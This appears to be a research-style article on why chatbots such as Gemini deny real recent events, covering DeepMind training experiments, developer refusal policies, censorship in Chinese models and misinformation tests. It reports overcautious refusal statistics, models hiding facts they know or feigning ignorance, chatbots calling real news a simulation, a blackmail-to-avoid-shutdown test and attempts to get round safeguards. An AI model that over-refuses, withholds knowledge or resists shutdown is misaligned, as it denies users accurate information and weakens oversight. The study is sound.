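The student developed date confusion when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when trained on responses from Olmo, Kimi or GLM. The student's score generally rose and fell with its teacher's, though for date confusion it was always lower.

Outdated knowledge may be necessary for a model to doubt a recent document, but it isn't sufficient. The student had the same training cutoff in every run, so it knew equally little about 2026 each time. Whether it doubted a document from 2026 depended on whose responses it had imitated.

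The team then mixed Gemini's responses with ones from the Olmo data. When it chose them at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. DeepMind takes this as mild evidence for a persona that each additional response would make a little more convincing. But a random half of Gemini's responses also contains about half of those that mention dates. Even if only the responses that mention dates caused the confusion, it would probably rise just as smoothly.

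### Why swapping worked and deleting did not

In a more targeted test, the team replaced or deleted the responses only for the 734 prompts (about 7 per cent of the total) where either response mentioned a date.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini responses | Present, almost as before |
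| Deleted | Olmo responses | Absent, as before |

Replacing 7 per cent of Gemini's responses removed a trait that survived when the team deleted the same 7 per cent. Deletion probably failed because it only removed examples of how to treat a date, leaving the model to infer this from the remaining 9,266 responses, all written by Gemini, which treats dates as suspect. The replacement responses show an assistant reading a date and doing the task. These direct examples seem to outweigh whatever the other responses imply.

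DeepMind doesn't know what the remaining responses convey. They may contain mild doubts that the filter missed, or they may portray the kind of assistant that would have such doubts. The team started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails, and its experiments narrow them down considerably for date confusion.

| Hypothesis | How it would work | Standing for date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples slip past the filter and the model exaggerates them | Open |
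| Subliminal learning | A teacher passes on traits through unrelated text to a student that started from the same initial settings | Unlikely, since the two Gemini models started from different ones |
| Persona from the first stage | SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Simple forms unlikely |
| Persona from SFT | The model infers a character from the responses it imitates | Open |
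| Gaps in the prompts | The prompts don't settle how to behave, so the model falls back on earlier habits | Unlikely, since Gemini's responses produced the trait on Olmo's prompts |
| Odd prompts | Unusual prompts distort the model whatever the responses are | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Fixed in the first stage | Any SFT data would lead to the trait | Ruled out, since other teachers' responses didn't |

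The timing also makes it less likely that Gemini was trained on text about its own reputation. If the other Gemini 3 models share the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their training data should contain little or nothing about the forum complaints of April 2025, let alone Karpathy's story.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar difference between deleting and replacing in OLMo2-1B, though they studied which year a model names, not whether it disbelieves one. They first removed every SFT example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data. The model still consistently named 2021, whereas a control model trained on the full data named 2023. They then kept all the examples but shifted every year in them by a fixed amount. When they moved the years forward by 200, the model named 2223. Across eight such shifts, it was never more than a year off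 the target. Replacement also has limits, because the verb tenses mostly didn't change to match.

### Reinforcement learning and simulation as explanations

DeepMind's results rule out the simplest version of Blair's theory, because Gemini doubts the date after SFT alone, without reinforcement learning of its own. The comparison with the public versions also suggests that the later training stages add little to its awareness of tests.

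However, the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the SFT responses in DeepMind's experiment. Reinforcement learning could have created the habit in an earlier model, whose responses then passed it on. DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning. The trait might even go back to Gemini 2.5, though no published experiment traces it that far. The student showed less date confusion than its teacher, so the trait should fade over several generations unless something renews it. That leaves some room for a continuing cause, but the experiment's 10,000 prompts may also transmit less than Google's full training data.

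The simulation explanation has less support, at least as an account of date confusion. DeepMind found 2,327 prompts, 23 per cent of the total, for which one of the responses mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. That share is surprisingly high for ordinary training prompts, and it may include many false positives because another model did the labelling. If a suspicion of simulation led to the doubts about dates, replacing these responses should have had a large effect, but it had no more effect than DeepMind would have expected from replacing the same share of responses at random. Replacing the responses to the 734 date prompts, less than a third as many, removed the trait.

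The two groups may overlap, but if the 2,327 had included most of the date prompts, replacing that larger group should also have removed the trait. The model seems to have learned little of its doubt about dates from the mentions of simulation.

The theory may therefore have the order of events backwards. Gemini learns from its teacher to find recent dates implausible, so when a document or search result contains one, it has to explain why. A simulation is one possible explanation. This fits jefftk's transcripts fairly well. In the one about Hegseth, Gemini treats the 2026 dates as "red flags" before it arrives at "alternate reality or satire". In April 2025, the same kind of doubt led Gemini 2.5 to blame typos and faulty clocks.

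But suspicion of simulations could still matter, because DeepMind measured doubts about the date. Replacing the 2,327 responses might have made Gemini less likely to call its search results simulated even if it kept doubting the year. Gemini does tend to suspect simulations. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind found that it often read contrived safety tests as puzzles or role-play. Those tests really were artificial, though, so the finding is weak evidence of how Gemini treats real news.

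DeepMind's other filters are relevant to the idea that resistance to attacks is to blame. In one run, the team replaced the responses to 210 prompts that one of the models had refused. In another, it replaced the responses to 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts. Neither change affected date confusion more than expected. This is weak evidence against a link with safety training in general, but no filter isolated prompt injection specifically.

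Summarizing a dated document also differs greatly from answering a question about a contested event. The 800 prompts don't involve an argument with a user, and the score combines doubts in the reasoning with doubts in the answer. The experiments are good evidence about where Gemini's disbelief comes from, but they don't measure how often that disbelief leads Gemini to tell a user that real news is fictional.

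### Other models and later versions

DeepMind describes date confusion as a trait that Gemini has and other models don't. It ran the 800 prompts on Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. A reader of Google DeepMind's update on LessWrong quickly tested three other open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The reader didn't have DeepMind's prompts and gave no figures, so the test is only a reason to check more models before treating the problem as Google's alone.

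Some models from other developers also react badly to dates, but in different ways. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) traced large losses of accuracy in two Llama 3 models mostly to refusals triggered by a date, but the dates responsible were years like 1963 and 3846. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that in January ChatGPT and Claude both denied that 2027 was next year and then corrected themselves. Both had the current year right, 2026, but were wrong about which year follows it. Gemini 3 answered this question correctly, which suggests that a model's ability to work with a date is separate from whether it treats the date as real.

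In April 2026, ChatGPT referred to "an increasingly sophisticated simulation", which sounds much more like Gemini. But this came late in the long argument about Maduro, so it may have followed from ChatGPT's earlier denials.

DeepMind's experiments cover Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The team warns that its finding about SFT may not hold for future versions and doesn't extend the finding to other developers' models.

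### The limits of filtering

According to DeepMind, deleting the training examples that show an unwanted habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove that habit from a model. Date confusion is one example. Another comes from a test in which an AI at a fictional company can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. When the student learned mostly from Olmo responses, adding Gemini's responses to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts increased the rate of blackmail. Those responses made up less than 1 per cent of the data, and someone looking for examples of blackmail might not have thought to remove them.

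Adding good examples looks more promising. A commenter on jefftk's post suggested training Gemini on a document about what it is like to be an AI model. The document would explain that the model's knowledge will become months out of date, and that search results will then surprise it as the news would surprise someone who had spent those months in a cave. Nobody has reported trying this with Gemini, but the result of DeepMind's swap is encouraging: 734 suitable responses were enough to change how the student treated dates.

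It is hard to find a teacher model without faults that the student might also learn. The Olmo responses that corrected the student came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both Chinese models. QwQ-32B belongs to the Qwen family, in which García-Ferrero and colleagues found models that withheld what they knew about politically sensitive subjects. DeepMind didn't test whether the student had also learned to withhold information. If the student had, it would accept that the year is 2026 but still avoid some questions about that year's events.

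## The view that developers make models avoid the subject

Some non-answers are company policy. In 2024 Meta, Google and Microsoft said publicly that they had stopped their chatbots from answering certain political questions. It is much less clear how many non-answers in 2026 result from such policies, or whether a policy could explain why a chatbot would call a real event fictional.

### Meta AI and the shooting in Butler

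On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports that hours later Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, replied that it had nothing recent or credible about an assassination attempt. ChatGPT called the rumours misinformation and, five hours after the shooting, still answered that there had been no attempt.

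Later that month, Kaplan (2024), then Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that Meta had programmed the assistant to give a generic message instead of answering questions about the shooting. Kaplan wrote that Meta did this because the early news was confused, with some claims that the attempt never happened, and the company preferred no answer to a wrong one. In "a small number of cases" the assistant answered anyway, and sometimes it said that there had been no attempt. Kaplan calls these replies hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a model makes up.

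Meta's admission about the block is easy to believe because it embarrassed the company. The claim that the denials were errors is more convenient for Meta, but ChatGPT's behaviour supports it. ChatGPT also denied that the shooting happened, and the Post contrasts it with the chatbots that were declining to discuss current events. So a block isn't needed to explain the denials. Meta's block was supposed to prevent them but sometimes failed.

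Two days after the shooting, Trump named JD Vance as his running mate. When the Post asked Meta AI about the choice, the assistant wrote an accurate answer naming Vance, then quickly deleted it and displayed "Thanks for asking" with a link to voting information. It evidently had access to that week's news, at least by then, which makes its earlier reply about the shooting hard to classify. If Meta programmed the "nothing recent or credible" message, the company presented its own decision not to answer as a lack of information. But if the model composed the reply, it may really have had no information about the shooting.

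### Election questions from 2024 to 2026

In December 2023, Google announced limits on what Gemini would say about elections, and in 2024 it applied similar limits to other products, including AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google said that users depended on it for "reliable and up-to-date information", particularly about federal and state elections. After the Butler shooting, Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* quoted Gemini's reply, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now." The restriction covered questions about the shooting because Trump was a political figure, even though the shooting wasn't an election.

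Microsoft told the Post that it was redirecting election questions from its Copilot chatbot to Bing search. Copilot wouldn't say who was running for president, yet it correctly answered direct questions about Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race almost as soon as he announced it. The redirection seems to have applied only to some phrasings.

Gemini's restriction outlasted the 2024 election. All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025) describes TechCrunch tests from March 2025 in which Gemini often refused political questions that Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT answered. Later that year, Lubin's *Google AI appears to block results for ‘Trump cognitive decline’* found that Google showed no AI Overview for a search on whether Trump was in cognitive decline, but showed one for the same search about Biden. Google replied that its systems decide automatically where a summary is useful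 and are "not always 100 percent consistent". One pair of searches isn't enough to tell whether the difference was political. Trump was the sitting president, so the search about him was also closer to current news, and Google says it may answer searches about current news with links.

By autumn 2026 Google had lifted its general restriction on Gemini. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared the leading developers' published policies and found that Google now allows answers to election questions. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, promises that Gemini and Google Search will give voters polling locations, registration deadlines and live results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar service inside ChatGPT, using data that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local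 officials. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, Anthropic shows a banner that points Claude's users to a voting resource, and Claude occasionally refuses a question. They found no election policy specific to the chatbots of Meta, Microsoft or xAI. They didn't test the products.

The old restrictions had a reasonable purpose, since a voter who trusts a wrong deadline may not get to vote, whereas a refusal only means having to look the date up. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an ongoing study of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of the products' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three. For one Michigan district, it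 gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of the tests had used its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the researchers say they got comparable results from the website.

Narrower restrictions, or something like them, have survived. On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, would not say who won the 2020 presidential election. TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) found that it sent users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while Gemini named Biden and gave the vote totals. UA.News' *Google AI Mode in the US avoided answering about the 2020 election* summarises further tests by the technology site Ars Technica, in which AI Mode also gave links instead of winners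 for 2012 and 2024 but answered directly about the other elections since 2000. Other members of Ars Technica's staff got answers for different sets of years. AI Mode named the winners when the connection made the user appear to be in Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada.

The next day Google blamed a "technical gap". In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'*, the company said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It said this had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. IBTimes UK acknowledges that there is no evidence of a political motive, though its headline suggests one.

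Google's explanation is plausible for 2020, and it would fit the foreign results if the check runs only in the United States. It doesn't account for 2012 or 2024. Even if it is entirely true, Google had evidently designed AI Mode to withhold an election result that it couldn't verify. AI Mode attributed its behaviour to strict safety filters, but UA.News points out that models don't always explain their own workings reliably.

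### The America.gov chatbot

A month earlier, the Trump administration had launched America.gov, a government information service whose chatbot runs on Gemini and xAI's Grok. TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that the chatbot at first named Biden as the winner and cited the National Archives. Trump has long denied that Biden won. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to reply instead that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

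The full headline of that article says the White House made the chatbot stop, but the text doesn't establish who changed it. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 a.m. the next day, the chatbot answered Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." A colleague in Arkansas who asked that morning got Biden's name, and Lotz did too by the time she published.

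David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question close to the model's limit for political content might fall on either side of it by chance. Gemini and Grok might treat the question differently, or the site might be showing a stored answer, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be responsible but said the guardrails could also be steering the chatbot towards what the president or his party wants.

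A new instruction seems the most likely cause of the change at the launch. Chance is a poor explanation for the timing of the first refusals, and a reply that lists election results as a kind of political commentary sounds like a model following an instruction. But a new instruction doesn't easily explain why two colleagues got different answers the next morning. Stored answers last only two hours, so they don't explain the difference either if the instruction dated from the day before. Chance or a difference between the two models may well have played a part by then. The chatbot was refusing to discuss the result, but in these reports it never denied that Biden had won.

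### Chinese models and politically sensitive subjects

García-Ferrero and colleagues gave three Chinese models from the Qwen family 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. The largest, with 80 billion parameters, refused or evaded 92 per cent of them. The other two, with 4 billion parameters each, refused or evaded 89 and 81 per cent.

Many earlier studies detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that would miss many of these models' refusals. For example, the researchers count one of Qwen's replies as a refusal even though Qwen never declines to answer. The reply says that the government encourages a "socialist core values-driven internet environment" and describes public discourse in China as vibrant. The researchers name several forms of refusal, which need to be checked for in different ways.

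| Form of refusal | What the reader gets | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A statement that the model won't answer | By its wording |
| Deflection | Remarks on a neighbouring topic | By comparing the reply with the question |
| Omission | An answer without the sensitive facts | By listing the facts a full answer would contain |
| Government-aligned answer | The official position, stated as fact | By knowing the official position |
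| Persuasive counter-narrative | An argument for another version of events | By checking independent sources |

Feigned ignorance is harder to detect than any of these, since its wording gives nothing away.

To count all the forms together, the researchers used another model as a judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They generated five answers to each prompt, and the judge gave each answer a label, *z*, of +1 for a refusal or −1 for anything else. It saw the final answers but not the visible reasoning. Each label then received a weight, *w*, which was larger if Qwen had assigned a higher probability to the words of that answer. The weights add up to 1, and the score for the prompt is

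*c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅*z*₅

A prompt counts as refused if *c* is above zero. With equal weights, three refusals and two proper answers would give 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2, so the prompt would count as refused even though Qwen answered it twice. Such splits were probably rare, because the researchers had Qwen choose the most probable next token every time, which should make the five answers nearly identical. The 92 per cent rate corresponds to 314 of the 340 prompts.

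The set consists of prompts that typically provoke refusals, so that figure doesn't apply to questions about China in general. Some of the prompts come close to incitement, and the researchers would consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable. The same model refused about 25 per cent of a separate set of questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. The two sets differ in more than their subject, but the gap in refusal rates is so large that China's politics very probably gets special treatment. The score combines every form of refusal, so it doesn't show how many of the 314 were open refusals and how many were evasions.

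Outdated knowledge can't be the main reason models avoid these subjects, since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, happened long before their training data ended. Official phrases in the answers could come from Chinese state media in that data, without anyone having taught the models to avoid a subject. But when the researchers suppressed the refusals, they found that these models also know facts they don't volunteer, which points to later training. This finding doesn't show who wanted that training or whether any official asked for it. The published rates cover the whole set of prompts, not Tiananmen in particular.

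Other developers' models avoid subjects too. García-Ferrero and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek suppresses references to government accountability and amplifies state-aligned language. Noels and colleagues found that all the major models, not only Chinese ones, refused or left out key facts on some politically sensitive topics. A reviewer for Android Authority found that DeepSeek wouldn't discuss China and Taiwan, but ChatGPT and Gemini would. He still thought Gemini was the most censored chatbot he had tried.

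### Guardrails on conspiracy theories

If developers choose which subjects a chatbot handles carefully, its behaviour should vary by topic. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in late 2024 with seven chat systems and nine conspiracy theories. Five theories were old, such as the claims that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. The other four, including the claim that the attempt on Trump's life was staged, concerned recent events. The researchers asked each system 5 to 15 questions per theory in the style of a "casually curious" user and classified the replies by hand.

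Unlike the Qwen study, this one recorded avoidance separately from non-committal answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only system that often avoided answering. It gave one of three similar stock replies to 36 questions, roughly two in five of those it received, judging by the size of the sample the researchers used to check their coding. One reply said Google was still working on how Gemini "can discuss elections and politics". The non-committal category was less reliable because the coders agreed only moderately on which replies belonged in it.

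The chatbots most consistently contradicted theories about September 11, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails (supposed secret spraying from aircraft) and Hurricane Milton. They less often contradicted claims that Trump had staged the shooting or rigged the 2024 election. They often presented conspiracy theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy alongside the official findings as if both were equally credible. They were most likely to express disapproval when a question involved racist claims, such as the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets. Leading questions made little difference. Chatbots contradicted the theory in 78 per cent of replies to leading questions and 73 per cent of replies to neutral ones.

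FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies design their guardrails selectively, paying particular attention to racism and national trauma. They inferred this from the replies, without access to the companies' systems. The training data could also produce some of this pattern. By 2024 it contained two decades of articles debunking the theories about September 11, but perhaps nothing about an election held that November. The chatbots still gave firm answers about Hurricane Milton, which was only weeks old, but a model can reject the idea that politicians steer hurricanes without data on this one. Gemini's stock replies are the clearest sign of a policy, since Google had announced one. They probably also help explain why the chatbots did poorly on the two Trump theories, because a chatbot that won't discuss an election can't debunk a claim about it.

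### Where a policy acts and what traces it leaves

A developer can enforce a policy outside the model, in the system prompt or through training.

| Where the policy acts | Likely traces | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| A filter outside the model | The same message every time, or a finished answer that disappears | Meta AI's deleted answer about Vance |
| The system prompt | Refusals that start or stop suddenly, while the same model answers in other products | Possibly America.gov |
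| Training | Refusals that persist when outsiders run the model without the company's app | Qwen |

These traces can mislead. A model can learn a stock phrase in training, and a company can change a filter as quickly as a system prompt. Asking the same question in more than one place helps. If a chatbot refuses in the company's app but answers through the company's programming interface, the restriction is probably in the app. Anthropic's objection to the voting study depends on this distinction. Researchers can also run an open model on their own computers, where the company has no filter. García-Ferrero and colleagues worked directly with Qwen's internal activity, so the refusals they measured must have come from the model itself.

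AI Mode doesn't fit neatly into the table. According to Google, it gave users a link instead of an answer when a verification step failed. Asking again sometimes produced the winner's name. An outsider who saw only the link could reasonably have suspected a filter, a system prompt or a search fault.

### Known policies and fiction labels

The policies that these companies have described tell chatbots to refuse, give a stock message or refer users to another source. None tells a chatbot to deny a real event or call it fictional. A developer who wants to stay out of a political argument gains little from a denial, which is easy to disprove and tends to attract reporters. After the Butler shooting, Meta defended its decision to block questions about it but treated the denials as faults to fix.

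A secret instruction remains possible, since companies don't always publish their system prompts. When Lotz asked the America.gov chatbot about its guardrails, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions. But people extract and publish such prompts, so a company would be taking a risk if it wrote down an order to deny the news.

Chinese models come closest to an exception. If a developer trains a model to argue for an official version of history that leaves out a massacre, the model may well deny that the massacre happened. The persuasive counter-narratives that García-Ferrero and colleagues mention could include denials of this kind, though their figures don't count them separately. Such denials would still differ from the replies about Maduro, where the chatbots had no obvious official version to defend.

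Policy might also cause denials indirectly. Suppose a developer stops a chatbot from looking up political news and relies on a filter to catch political questions. Any question that gets past the filter goes to a model that has only its old training data and may deny the event. Something like this may have happened to Meta AI in July 2024, although Kaplan doesn't say whether the assistant had searched for news before it denied the shooting. Researchers could test this explanation by asking a restricted chatbot about political and non-political events from the same day and comparing how often it denies each kind.

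## The view that doubting an unverified claim is right

People also ask chatbots about events that never happened. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. In the test that Huo describes, NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all rejected the premise.

WIRED's question about Venezuela had the same form. A chatbot that accepts the premise of every such question will eventually explain why Ukraine carried out an attack that Russia carried out. This is a good reason to doubt the premise, but a much weaker reason to reply "That didn't happen".

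### Refusing and repeating falsehoods

NewsGuard regularly tests how leading chatbots handle ten false claims from the news. The researchers put each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results from August 2025 with those from a year earlier. In the table, the debunking figures are what remains after subtracting the other two.

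| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Once the chatbots could search the web, they stopped refusing, but they often relied on unreliable pages. A NewsGuard press release (2025) adds the first two rows together, and by that measure the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent.

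Which measure is better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a repeated falsehood. Repeated falsehoods rose by 17 percentage points while refusals fell by 31, so the chatbots got worse overall if a repeated falsehood is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal (31 ÷ 17). False news seems likely to meet that threshold, since someone who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

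However, the figures compare two single months, and the claims tested change each time. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that the chatbots repeated 20 per cent of the false claims and left 5 per cent unanswered. The repetition rate therefore rose almost as much from July to August as it did over the whole year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%", lower than in August but not clearly part of a trend. NewsGuard ran the test again in May 2026, but the public summary doesn't include a rate.

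The scores for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each gets only 30 prompts. The Decoder reports error rates of 10 per cent for Claude and 16.67 per cent for Gemini in August 2025, a difference of two prompts. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, a change too large to dismiss as an effect of the small number of prompts.

The malicious prompts also raise the averages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports that NewsGuard tested voice versions of the chatbots on 20 false claims. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated 5 per cent of them in reply to neutral questions. With leading questions, ChatGPT repeated 10 per cent and Gemini 20 per cent, and when the researchers asked for a radio script containing the falsehood, the rates were 50 and 45 per cent. A person who asks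 for such a script already knows what he wants it to say, so the chatbot hasn't misled him, though it may help him mislead others. But the NPR test used only neutral and leading questions, and the chatbots still failed to debunk the story about a quarter of the time.

A more serious limitation of all these tests is that every claim in them is false, so a chatbot that answered "That didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score. Amazon's Alexa+ rejected all 20 claims in the voice test, which Amazon attributes to its use of trusted news sources such as Reuters. Amazon may well be right, but the test can't show whether Alexa+ would have accepted a true story that sounded just as strange.

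### Errors in both directions

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims it was about to fact-check. In five months the chatbots made 39 major errors, mostly by accepting claims too readily. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all said a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real.

Only about four of the 39 errors were denials of something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro twice said that footage of a market fire from 2020 was AI-generated, the second time after Full Fact had published its correction. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York and that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. But fact-checkers spend most of their time on false claims, so the sample gives chatbots far more chances to accept false claims than to deny true ones. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions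 it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had sent links to social media posts rather than the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. These are fair points about what most users would see. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when a search could have found Full Fact's own articles.

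Chatbots may also accept false claims and reject true ones about the same event. In September 2025 a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The AFP report *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, published in The Star, describes what chatbots' accounts on X posted afterwards. Perplexity's account stated that Kirk was "still alive". Grok's called a genuine video of the shooting a "meme edit". It also named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the gunman, and wrongly attributed this to news outlets such as CNN. Grok lacked a way to tell good evidence from bad, so making it more sceptical in general might have protected the banker but would not have corrected the reply about the video.

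Web search can supply some of that evidence. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026), a reporter tried seven prompts about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. All three chatbots treated the death of Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as real, though it was at least as startling as Maduro's capture. They also rejected an invented agreement, the "Geneva Accord of February 15, 2026".

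That second result is less impressive because the wording of the prompt hinted that the accord might not exist. It described the accord as having "supposedly" delayed the strikes and included instructions for what to do "if this accord does not exist". Another prompt was a better test, apparently by accident. It mentioned the "2025 fall of President Assad", who lost power in Syria in December 2024. Gemini replied that his government had fallen in June 2025. It took the wrong year from the reporter's question and added the month, though Tom's Guide calls this a fabrication by Gemini.

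### How much doubt the evidence justifies

A worked example can show how much doubt is reasonable for a model that can't search. All the numbers in it are assumptions. Suppose the model puts the chance that a particular dramatic event has happened since its training cutoff at 1 per cent. The odds that the event is real are then 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says how to update those odds when evidence arrives:

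new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the event is real ÷ how likely it is if the event is not real)

The first piece of evidence is the question itself. After a real capture, millions of people want to know why it happened, but few ask about one that nobody has reported. Suppose the question is 50 times more likely when the event is real. The odds then rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a chance of about 34 per cent. If the user also cites several news outlets, and that is 20 times more likely when the event is real, the odds rise to 1,000:99, a chance of about 91 per cent.

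| What the model has to go on | Odds that the event is real | Chance | Reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its training data | 1 to 99 | 1% | None, since nobody has asked |
| A question that assumes the event | 50 to 99 | 34% | "This may have happened after my data ends. I can't tell." |
| The question and several cited outlets | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | "It probably happened, though I can't check." |

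At 34 per cent, the event probably did not happen, so a model that accepted the premise would be making a mistake. But a flat denial would be wrong about one time in three, and nine times in ten after the user has cited the outlets. Only the 1 per cent figure would support a denial, and it applies only before anyone has asked the question the model is answering.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 50. When a hoax is going around, many people ask about an event that didn't happen, so a question is weaker evidence that the event is real. With a factor of 5, the chance that it happened would be only about 5 per cent after the question and about 50 per cent after the outlets. People do say "that didn't happen" when they are 95 per cent sure. Even so, a model gains very little by leaving out the possibility that it is out of date, which takes only one sentence to mention. The case against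 flat denial therefore depends partly on how easy it is to admit doubt.

The factor of 20 could also be too high. A user can forge an article, and five websites that copy one report count as only one source. In the worst case the pasted text is no evidence either way, and the chance that the event happened stays the same. That chance should fall only if the text looks more like a forgery than like a real article, and a byline with missing spaces is poor evidence of forgery. In the long argument about Maduro, ChatGPT treated each new article as part of a more elaborate simulation. That is very hard to defend on any plausible numbers, because the articles should at least have made ChatGPT less sure of itself.

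A search can justify much more confidence that an event is real, or that it isn't. If the model starts from 34 per cent and finds reports from several established outlets, which would be 1,000 times more likely if the event were real, the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. If it instead finds no reports, and this is 100 times more likely if the event isn't real, the chance drops to about 0.5 per cent, and the model can reasonably say that the event didn't happen. This is why it was fine for the chatbots to reject the Geneva Accord outright.

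### What a good answer contains

A chatbot that can search should do so before it expresses doubt about a recent event. If it can't search, a good reply to the Maduro question might be: "My training data ends in September 2024, when Maduro was president. US forces may have captured him since then, but I can't check. Any major news site will tell you." This reply gives the date after which the chatbot is unreliable, admits that the event may be real and tells the user how to find out.

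A chatbot that doubts a claim should say so early in its reply. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Its warning that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but don't excuse the paragraphs above them. NPR didn't count the reply as debunking the claim. A reply that opens by denying a real event and mentions only at the end that the chatbot's data is old has the same problem.

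A good answer also separates whether something happened from how to judge it. The capture of Maduro is a fact, but people disagree about whether it was an arrest or a kidnapping. A chatbot that treats the whole subject as disputed will wrongly cast doubt on the capture itself. Similarly, in the monastery question, somebody did bomb the building and only the blame was false, so denying the attack would have been as wrong as blaming Ukraine. Sometimes only a number is in doubt. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

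Models often get these distinctions wrong. *RefusalBench* counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason, such as missing information or a false premise. A model that mistakes missing information for a false premise would make the Maduro error. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73 per cent, when models had one text to work from. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4 per cent, when they had several, which is closer to what a search returns. Newer models may do better, though larger size and longer reasoning didn't help the ones in this test.

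Training a model to be more cautious overall is a poor solution. On the single texts, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 per cent of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it could have answered.

### The developers' rules

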